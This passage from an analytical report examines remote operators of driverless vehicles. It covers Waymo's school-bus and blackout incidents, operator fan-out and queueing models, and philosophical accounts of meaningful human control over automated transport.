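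On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles. It will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is hidden, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents "most" represents. They also don't know how many involved a remote operator.

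Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see the cars. The first incident in Waymo's chronology, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

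Koopman expected NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to finish its final report, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Koopman asks how anyone can be confident that a company's fix works after earlier fixes have failed. For remote assistance, a company would have to test the operators' answers as well as the software. It would need to know how often operators answer safety-critical questions wrongly, and how often the car then acts on the mistake.

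### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January, eleven days after the Austin event, an agent in Novi dealt with a very different situation. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the road in front of it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo car with nobody aboard, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. According to Shepardson's report, Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. NTSB has not published an impact speed.

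The Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately. No remote operator could have intervened in time to prevent the collision, but the agent helped afterwards by calling 911 and later giving the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. By the NTSB's account, the car moved to the kerb only after receiving these directions, whereas the Cruise car had pulled over by itself.

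Calling for help and repositioning the car required more judgement than answering a yes-or-no question. But NTSB does not say how the agent learned of the collision, how soon they called 911 or what they checked before telling the car to move. NHTSA is investigating Waymo's response after the impact as well as the car's speed and caution near the school. A collision with a child is easier to recognise as an emergency than a flashing light on the other side of the road. The agent in Santa Monica may have done better because the role was broader, because the scene was clearer or because they were a different person.

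### Short questions or fuller context

An operator can answer a short question quickly, and the software can use a "yes" or "no" without interpreting a paragraph of advice. When every operator gets the same wording, a company can also measure how often people get each question wrong and train them accordingly.

Extra evidence can also make things worse, as the rear-view picture did in Mutzenich's research. An operator with six camera feeds, a map and a replay might miss a stop arm that would have been obvious in one good photograph.

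But speed had little value in Austin. The car was already stopped, and if the bus was loading, the law required the car to wait. An operator who spent another ten seconds checking the stop arms would have delayed the car by ten seconds at most. The argument for quick answers is stronger when a car is blocking an ambulance or when many vehicles are waiting for the same few operators.

Designers could add context without making the question much longer. They could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its red lights are flashing or its stop arms are out. They could offer "I can't tell" as an answer and replay the last few seconds before the car stopped. The screen could also warn that the car will pass the bus if the answer is "No", which would at least make the consequence clear to an operator who thought they were only labelling a picture.

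Companies could test these changes on past requests. Aurora records each session from the moment an operator opens the assistance tool, links it to that operator and reviews recordings to improve its products. A company with a similar archive could reword old requests, show them to other operators and check their answers against what the vehicle later encountered. The test should include many cases in which passing traffic gave a misleading impression.

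### Whether the car should follow a wrong answer

In Austin, the car accepted the agent's wrong answer despite the companies' assurances. The NTSB has not said how much confidence the software assigned to the signals being active.

Some simple arithmetic shows why one answer might not be enough. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that a bus's signals are active, and operators answer this question wrongly 5% of the time, whichever answer is correct. (These numbers are invented.) After an operator says "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

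(0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = about 7%

Whether 7% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly passing a school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance is below about 1%. At 7%, it should wait or ask somebody else, even though the operator is probably right. A second operator's "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.4% if the two operators' errors were independent. But if they saw the same unclear picture and ambiguous question, they could easily make the same mistake, and the second answer would reduce the chance much less.

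A car that rejects an operator's advice too readily also causes problems. It could stay stopped for a broken-down bus whose lights are stuck on, or when the operator can see a police officer waving traffic through. Companies employ remote operators partly because software handles such cases badly. The software also handled school buses wrongly in autumn 2025, so it would be odd to let it always overrule operators about them.

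It seems better to make "go" harder to authorize than "stay". Either the software or the operator alone could keep a stationary car where it is. To pass a possible school bus, the software would need either its own evidence that the signals are off or the agreement of a second operator who has seen fuller evidence. The car would keep checking as it moved and stop again if it detected a stop arm. This would take up more of operators' time and sometimes hold up traffic, and it would be dangerous in places where a car shouldn't stay stopped, such as a railway crossing.

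Waymo describes its operators as advisers. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that they are drivers "in a very real sense", although they do not steer the car continuously. In Austin, the car waited for the agent's answer and moved once the agent said "No". If the car had needed a second source of evidence before passing the bus, the agent's answer would have been closer to the advice Waymo describes.

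## One operator for many vehicles

Asking a second operator to check a possible school bus takes time that companies hope to spread over many vehicles. A safety driver sitting in the car looks after only that car, so remote operation saves labour only if one person can look after several. Researchers call the number of vehicles one operator can handle the fan-out.

### The fan-out formula

The idea comes from work on teams of robots in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long an operator can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put things right. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, built an equation from similar quantities, and later researchers usually write it like this:

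FO = NT / IT + 1

While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator has time to help NT / IT others, and the "plus one" counts the first vehicle. If each vehicle can run unattended for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help, an operator can handle 30 / 1 + 1 = 31 vehicles.

This assumes that only one vehicle has a problem at a time and that the operator notices each problem immediately. An operator with 31 vehicles would also be busy every minute of the shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would reduce the 31 vehicles to 21.

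Missy Cummings, who now expects robotaxis to freeze in front of motorcades, was at MIT when she and Paul Mitchell extended the formula. They added the time that vehicles spend waiting for a person, which they divided into three parts:

- **Interaction wait (WTI)** is the time a vehicle waits while the operator works out what is wrong and sends a solution.
- **Queue wait (WTQ)** is the time it waits while the operator is helping another vehicle.
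- **Situation-awareness wait (WTSA)** is the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

The second and third parts make up the general wait time, WT:

WT = Σ WTQᵢ (i = 1 to X) + Σ WTSAⱼ (j = 1 to Y)

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

X is the number of queues that build up, and Y is the number of periods in which a vehicle waits because the operator has lost situation awareness. IT(WTI) means that the interaction time already includes the interaction wait, not that the two are multiplied.

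Suppose the operator in the example needs two more minutes per vehicle to rebuild the context. The denominator rises from one minute to three, so the fan-out falls from 31 to 30 / 3 + 1 = 11. Cummings and Mitchell would count the two minutes as interaction time if the operator had already turned to the vehicle, and as a situation-awareness wait if the operator had not yet noticed the problem, but the fan-out is the same in both cases. The vehicles would have to run unaided for 90 minutes instead of 30 to bring it back to 31.

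Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast, and it would be hard to use for staffing. The length of the queue depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to supply, so somebody has to measure the waits first. While one vehicle queues, the operator is working on another, so the formula arguably counts some minutes twice. By contrast, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticises older fan-out models as too optimistic and argues that their variables mix up what robots can do with how people behave.

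### Four drones at once

Cummings and Mitchell tested the extended formula on 12 people, mostly military personnel and officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated attack drones. The drones flew planned routes to their targets, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Some participants had only a table of times, while at the highest level of automation the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each participant did an easier session with 7 changes of plan and a harder one with 13.

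On average, a drone waited 81.5 seconds while a participant worked on its problem, 35.0 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds when the participant hadn't realised that it needed anything. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

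Adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36% for participants with the most automation and by up to 67% for the others. Participants struggled most with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each version of the software, and none had operated real drones. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds don't apply to a real control room. Cummings and Mitchell also couldn't isolate the time people needed to reorient after switching drones. They tracked mouse movements and clicks, which show when a person selects a drone but not when they understand its situation.

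There is less experimental evidence on ships and cars. Still, people in Veitch and colleagues' ship simulator and in the *Introducing ROADS* study also coped less well when more things needed their attention at once. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation in which one person supervises aircraft, surface vessels and underwater craft together. The fan-out formula doesn't suit such a mixed group because it treats all the vehicles as identical.

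In a pool like Waymo's, the car alerts an operator, which should eliminate much of the unnoticed waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured. This doesn't help when a car fails to detect that it is in trouble, and cars may still have to queue for an operator.

### When many vehicles ask at once

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how queues form. It assumes that:

- 3,000 vehicles are on the road
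- each asks for help once every 10 minutes
- each request takes one operator one minute.

The fleet sends 300 requests a minute, which keep 300 operators busy, or one for every ten vehicles. But 300 operators would not be enough, because the requests don't arrive evenly. If 320 arrive in one minute, 20 vehicles have to wait, and the operators have no spare time to catch up.

A small reserve solves this problem as long as the requests are independent. If their lengths also vary randomly around the one-minute average, standard queueing theory predicts that with 320 operators, about one request in six would have to wait, and that wait would average three seconds. Large pools are efficient because a busy moment in one city usually coincides with a quiet one somewhere else.

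That no longer holds when many vehicles need help for the same reason. Suppose a power cut prompts 1,000 of the cars to send one extra request each in the same minute. This would raise the day's total of 432,000 requests by only 0.2%, so the surge would barely show in a daily average. If all 320 operators handled only the extra requests, they would clear them in about three minutes. If routine requests kept arriving at the usual rate, only 20 operators would be free for the extra work, and they would need 50 minutes. The actual time would be somewhere in between, partly because a car stuck waiting sends no routine requests.

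### Staffing models for driverless fleets

Published estimates of how many operators a fleet needs vary widely, mainly because they assume different things about what the operators do. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation by the transport researcher Noah Goodall for a future in which every vehicle in the United States drives itself. Goodall assumed that each vehicle would need five minutes of help once every 397 hours, and concluded that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country.

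On those assumptions, one operator could keep up with nearly 4,800 moving vehicles. Waymo had about 43 vehicles per operator in February 2026. The 397-hour figure is the average time between disengagements, when the automation stopped driving, for Waymo's test cars in California in 2018. Today's cars also send requests for people to confirm choices and check cabins, which a count of disengagements would leave out. Waymo may also keep operators in reserve, and its letter to Senator Markey doesn't give enough detail to separate these two explanations for the lower ratio.

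*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) modelled a service in which many operators assist one car at once. As the car approaches a difficult spot, software simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends each to a different person, who chooses or draws a path, so the car has advice ready for whichever situation it meets. Daw and colleagues worked out how to choose a staffing level from the probability that demand will exceed capacity, and concluded that even this arrangement would be substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. Their mathematics allows for requests that arrive in related bursts, but the batches they describe for driverless cars come from a single car, not from hundreds of cars stopped by the same event.

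Remote driving needs many more people. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, 0.6 operators per truck were enough for trucks to complete all their tours with almost no queue. That is 40% fewer people than one driver per truck, whereas Waymo's ratio would save nearly all of the drivers. A lower ratio was enough if remote driving started at 8 a.m. instead of midnight or 5 a.m., so even in ordinary conditions the number of operators needed depends on when the work arrives.

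Waymo reports 70 operators for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which limits how often each car can request help. If each request took one minute, the operators could answer 70 a minute, and they would reach that capacity if each car sent a request every 43 minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. According to Fortune, they made up nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

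Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also ask a remote operator to confirm its choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages. During this larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

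Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. A Mission District resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. The table gives a timeline of the evening, based on text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

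| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 6 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the reported locations are clear, and that staff had cleared them before 7 p.m. |

Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

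At a conference in January, a Waymo representative told a commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*, citing the Chronicle, says that a judge rebuked Waymo's lawyers for withholding the number as a trade secret. Waymo then reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, which counts any stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

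SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and one car could have stopped several times. Waymo said the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of cases. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve it.

According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that police had to help clear cars from at least four intersections. Waymo also kept one emergency-department employee on hold for nearly an hour. The company told city supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed its hotline for first responders as well. Firefighters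 and police knew which cars most urgently needed to move, but they too had to wait for Waymo to answer.

### What went wrong

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the blackout an "operational management failure", in which Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thinks the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

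The timeline supports him on that point, as Waymo kept carrying passengers for about two hours after 4 p.m. Suspending service earlier would have reduced the backlog because fewer cars would have been sending requests about dark signals. It would not have prevented the backlog entirely, since the cars would still have needed to finish trips and find places to park.

A rough calculation also suggests that timing was the problem. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, the 70 or so operators Waymo has on duty could have finished in 100 minutes with no other work. But they had other work in several cities, and the requests came in a spike.

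The software was a little more to blame than Koopman's description suggests, because it generated requests for people to confirm that cars could cross dark signals, even though the cars could cross thousands of them. But Waymo's managers had chosen to keep that precaution as the fleet grew past 2,500 vehicles, and had chosen how many operators to employ. In that sense it was a management failure, even if changing the software was the quickest remedy.

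Waymo also had some warning. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) asked what robotaxis would do if an earthquake or another disaster knocked out communications or traffic signals. It noted that the city's emergency responders had already reported dozens of cases of robotaxis interfering with their work.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* offers a different explanation, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the 5G network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but regulators required them to have one. Lost connections may explain some of the stopped cars, but they can't explain the backlog, since a request has to reach Waymo before it can join the queue.

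Riggs thinks less human involvement would make the cars safer. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings instead calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Enough backup operators for a citywide blackout would be idle on most days, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for them.

### Cars that block one another

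More operators would not necessarily have cleared the streets. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He argues that freeing them may require someone to move certain cars first, or several together, which is difficult when a company treats each car as independent.

Suppose three Waymos are lined up at a junction where the traffic lights are out. The third car asked for help first, so an operator answers it first and correctly confirms that it may treat the signal as a four-way stop. The car still can't move because two others are in front of it. The operator has used a minute, the front car is still waiting, and the third car may have to ask again when it reaches the junction. Someone who could see all three would answer the front car first, and might also send approaching cars down another street.

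Smith suspects that the industry has a wider problem with how it sorts, queues and assigns requests when they exceed capacity. A poor system, he writes, could create "spiraling delays" longer than the shortage of operators alone would cause. He had not seen Waymo's system and presents this as speculation. He also suggests that the cars may have rejected whatever the operators recommended, but that is harder to reconcile with Waymo's report that nearly all the cars eventually drove on.

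He also considers a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 may be the better label. By that test, a car waiting for confirmation in the middle of a junction hasn't reached a safe state just because it has stopped.

Coordinated vehicles could in principle ease traffic for everyone during a blackout. *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (2023) simulated an intersection where all the signals suddenly went dark. Without robot vehicles, traffic was gridlocked within 15 minutes. When half of the vehicles were robots trained to coordinate the flow, no congestion formed. The robots did not have to ask anybody for permission or deal with fire engines or police officers directing traffic by hand. The result supports coordinating a fleet,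 but it doesn't show that human operators could do it under pressure.

### Waymo's changes and the Fourth of July

After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also began revising its confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet. According to SFCTA, by the March hearing Waymo had given hotline staff more training and created a system for triaging problems. World Journal adds that the company had improved its procedure for escalating cases in which a car must move urgently, and had put incident managers on standby during big events such as the Super Bowl. Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

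Better information about outages should reduce requests during the next blackout, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo once thought necessary. It will not help much in a flood or an earthquake, when cars would send requests about other things. Triage could help in any emergency if someone at Waymo knows which cars are blocking an ambulance.

San Francisco's streets jammed again on 4 July 2026. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter from Lurie to the state's transportation secretary saying that by the end of the fireworks, robotaxis "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) also links the gridlock to Waymo's cars. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. Lurie blamed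 the jam on the cars' difficulty coping with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, which an update about power cuts would not address. Neither he nor Waymo mentions a backlog of requests in the statements Barmann quotes, so the cause may have been different this time.

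## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to people who understand it and can take responsibility for it. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote operators had the authority to answer every waiting car but did not have enough time to do so. The operator in Austin gave the wrong answer despite having enough time. People took part in the decisions in both cities but may still have lacked meaningful control.

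### From weapons to transport

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. From 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 argued that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and be morally responsible for them. The phrase appealed to diplomats partly because it stressed the quality of control. A person can be "in the loop" but have little influence. But policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what "meaningful" meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one that would also suit self-driving cars. Hoem and colleagues later applied the term to road, sea, rail and air transport.

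The debate arose from a worry about what philosophers call the responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers cannot fully predict its behaviour and its users cannot fully control it. If it harms someone, people will want to hold somebody responsible but may find nobody who deserves the blame.

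*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) describes four kinds of responsibility gap, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021. The gap Matthias described is the culpability gap. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision. In a moral accountability gap, the people who work with a system can no longer explain their own behaviour to one another. In an active responsibility gap, they don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A remote operator who thinks of a question about a school bus as picture labelling could have an active responsibility gap.

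Hoem and colleagues note that Volvo and Mercedes-Benz have accepted responsibility for their autonomous cars. This helps injured people get compensation, but a company can promise to pay even if no one there understands what its cars will do. Calvert and colleagues mention the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that human responsibility may not always be necessary, but reply that the world does not currently work this way, least of all in traffic.

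### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise good reasons to go outside and help an injured stranger, but be unable to leave the house. It would be unfair to blame them, because their fear overrides those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated vehicle as part of the means by which people decide and act, and apply a similar test to the people and the vehicle together.

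Their first condition, tracking, is that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It must also respond to the relevant facts. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. For a car near a school, the test might look like this:

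- If a child were in the road, the car would detect the child and stop.
- If no child were in the road, the car would not detect one and would drive on.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They accept that reliability need not be perfect and that somebody has to decide how much is enough for each purpose.

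Tracking does not always mean obeying the operator. In an example from *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), an animal is blocking a car's lane, and a remote operator reasonably lets the car cross a solid line to get past. If the operator tried to guide the same car into a wall, the car should reject the instruction. The reasons a system should track can come from operators, designers or lawmakers. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not a driver's own interpretation of them.

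Calvert and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which are specific and personal, from distal reasons, which are more general. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. Something like this happened when Waymo's cars encountered school buses. In autumn 2025, the software followed a rule against blocking priority vehicles and drove past buses while children were getting on and off. In January, a car acted on an operator's answer although the law required it to wait.

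The operator in January presumably also wanted to protect the pupils, but had a false belief about the bus. The tracking condition covers this too, because a system that people use to make decisions has to keep their beliefs accurate. An assessor should therefore examine the remote operator's camera views and the wording of the car's question. A car could follow its operator's instructions correctly and still fail the condition because its screen misled the operator.

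### The tracing condition

A drunk driver may be unable to control a car at the moment of a crash. We still hold the driver responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to systems that many people design and use.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

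The same person has to meet both requirements. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that military commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training, so no one meets both requirements even though everyone means well.

A system can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose a shuttle recognises school buses by their yellow paint. It stops for every school bus on its test route but would drive past a white one. Its chief engineer knows this and accepts responsibility for running it anyway.

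Suppose its successor recognises buses by their lights and stop arms, and reliably stops for them. The engineers know in which weather it might fail, but think the remote operators are responsible for what it does on the road. The operators accept this responsibility, but believe the shuttle never misses a bus. The shuttle meets the tracking condition in the weather it was built for but fails the tracing condition, so nobody will think to take it off the road when the weather changes.

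Operators also have a duty to check their equipment. Jeroen van den Hoven argues that an airline pilot should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's automation will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for what follows. If the pilot could not have known, responsibility may lie with the designers, who have to make such checks possible. Before a shift, a remote operator could find out which cameras they can open and how quickly a car responds to a stop command. But an employee can't easily refuse to work at a badly designed workstation, so in practice much of this duty falls on the employer.

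### A stop button and an empty cab

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote an example of a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". This person can affect the outcome but has no other option and too little information to judge whether to press the button. They also cannot influence earlier decisions that may matter more, such as what makes the light go on.

In the Watchkeeper crash, the engine button worked as designed, but Pilot 1 used it to bring down an aircraft that was safely climbing away. Calvert and colleagues call the ability to work a vehicle's controls "operational control" and argue that people can have it without having meaningful control.

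An operator with a stop button also has to know what to look for. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) argues that people can monitor effectively only with a defined objective, meaning they know what to detect, identify or react to. "Watch the fleet and stop anything that looks wrong" is too vague to meet that condition. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example on a railway crossing. A stop button gives more control over vehicles like the hospital carts in Trondheim, which move at walking pace and can usually stop without endangering anyone.

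A driverless metro train can be under meaningful human control. Its engineers have closed off the track and put barriers along the platforms, so the train rarely meets a situation that calls for moral judgement. If the engineers understand the train's limits and accept responsibility for them, the system can meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend the same approach, such as separate lanes, for cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians.

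People can therefore exercise control in advance. Mark Roorda, who writes on military law, argued that commanders can control an autonomous weapon by following proper targeting procedures before they launch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be immediate, but they doubt that following a procedure is enough, because commanders may not understand the weapon or feel responsible for what it does. A remote operations manager who approves driverless cars for a new city is in much the same position as these commanders.

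### The human-factors definition

Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as the ability of a system to be controlled by humans, within the limits of human abilities, so as to avoid accidents that affect health, safety, security or the environment. The system includes people, technology and organisation. Johnsen and Park prefer the term to "human oversight", which the EU's AI Act uses, because meaningful human control also covers how companies design their technology and organise their work.

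By this definition, control depends on whether an operator can notice a problem, understand it and act in time. A company maintains control through a cycle of design, operation and learning from accidents. Johnsen and Park prefer removing hazards through design to training people to cope with them, and they prioritize learning from accidents over blaming people.

The two accounts often lead to the same criticism. On ships with dynamic positioning, a computer controls the thrusters to hold the vessel in place. According to Calvert and colleagues, operators described the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", because when something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and gave no clear overview. Johnsen and Park would call this poor alarm design. Calvert and colleagues, who include Johnsen, also treat it as a failure to meet the tracing condition, since operators did not properly understand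 the whole system.

But the accounts can lead to different verdicts about a remote operator. The cases in the table are invented, and the verdicts are what the two definitions seem to imply.

| Case | Tracking and tracing | Johnsen and Park's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A car handles sudden hazards well and its engineers answer for it, but the remote operator always connects too late to help | Under meaningful control | Probably not, because nobody can step in |
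| An operator can stop a ferry safely and in time, but the operator and the software supplier each think the other is responsible for it | Not under meaningful control, unless someone else meets the tracing condition | Under meaningful control |
| An operator can prevent a drone from crashing but cannot stop it from filming people's gardens | Not under meaningful control, if the residents' objections are relevant | Under meaningful control, because no accident results |

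The first case matters most for robotaxis. Johnsen and Park write that people should remain "decisively engaged" and able to intervene, but nobody outside a car can intervene when a hazard develops in under a second. A broader reading of their definition would count the engineers' work as human control and reconcile the two accounts. But the definition would then no longer show that the operator is powerless, which a company should know before it calls that operator a safeguard.

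Johnsen and Park's definition seems more useful for designing the operator's job because it leads to measurable questions about time, workload and alarms. But it does not settle who should answer for the result. A company could give an operator an excellent screen and plenty of time and still leave it unclear who is responsible for the vehicle.

### Tracking and tracing as safety barriers

Hoem and colleagues try to fit the two conditions into the bowtie model, a diagram safety engineers use that has a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right limit the harm. Hoem and colleagues put tracking on the left, because a person can intervene before a fault becomes dangerous. They put tracing on the right, because a person who understands the system knows how to limit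 the consequences.

This doesn't match the original conditions very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is for more than finding someone to blame after an accident. It requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent one. Their tracking condition doesn't depend on whether a person can take over. Both conditions apply on both sides of the diagram, as these examples show.

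| | Before the dangerous event | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A car stays where it is while a school bus loads | A car that has hit someone does not drive on |
| Tracing | An engineer learns that new software handles school buses badly and withdraws it | An operator knows how to get a drifting ferry anchored |

The Cruise dragging incident is difficult to place in Hoem and colleagues' version of the bowtie. The car had already hit the pedestrian when its software misclassified the crash and the car began moving again. This was a tracking failure, but it happened on the right-hand side of the bowtie.

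The diagram is still a useful reminder to plan for both prevention and rescue. Calvert and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 100 shipping accidents, which concluded that autonomous ships would be less likely to run aground. But groundings and fires would probably have worse consequences, because nobody would be aboard to deal with them.

### Limits at sea

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. In their view, a human operator must be significantly involved in the system's decisions and have the expertise to evaluate them. But shipowners want autonomous vessels partly so that people no longer have to be involved. If an operator checks every important decision, the vessel loses much of its speed and efficiency, but an operator who has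 to keep up with the vessel ends up approving decisions without being able to assess them properly.

Human control is also harder in practice at sea, where ships far from land have little bandwidth. Radio hardly works under water and sound signals are slow, so nobody can supervise every decision of an underwater vehicle. Albrecht and colleagues accept that remote operators may still be able to intervene meaningfully without the physical cues a crew has on board, but warn that safety may suffer.

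They think other forms of oversight, combined with more testing and stricter governance, can be enough for autonomous ships whose risks are demonstrably low. Where responsibility gaps are intolerable, as with weapons, they would rule out highly autonomous systems and use software only to support human decisions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the incompatibility comes from Albrecht and colleagues' definition, which ties control to individual decisions. On their own account, an underwater vehicle that loses contact and surfaces as its engineers planned can remain under meaningful control. That seems right for a vehicle with a narrow, well-tested task.

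It is less convincing for the systems that Albrecht and colleagues find most promising, which come up with their own solutions in unfamiliar places. The more inventive a vessel is, the harder it is to show in advance that it would respond properly to the relevant reasons. It may also be hard to find anyone who understands what the vessel might do. So even under the broader definition, people can give a vessel only so much freedom while keeping meaningful control of it.

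### Vagueness

Albrecht and colleagues argue that there is no agreement on what meaningful human control is, and that people who call for it often do not say whether they want safety, responsibility or something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not settle whose reasons count, which of those reasons are relevant or how reliably the system must respond to them, and someone has to decide all three before applying their tracking condition.

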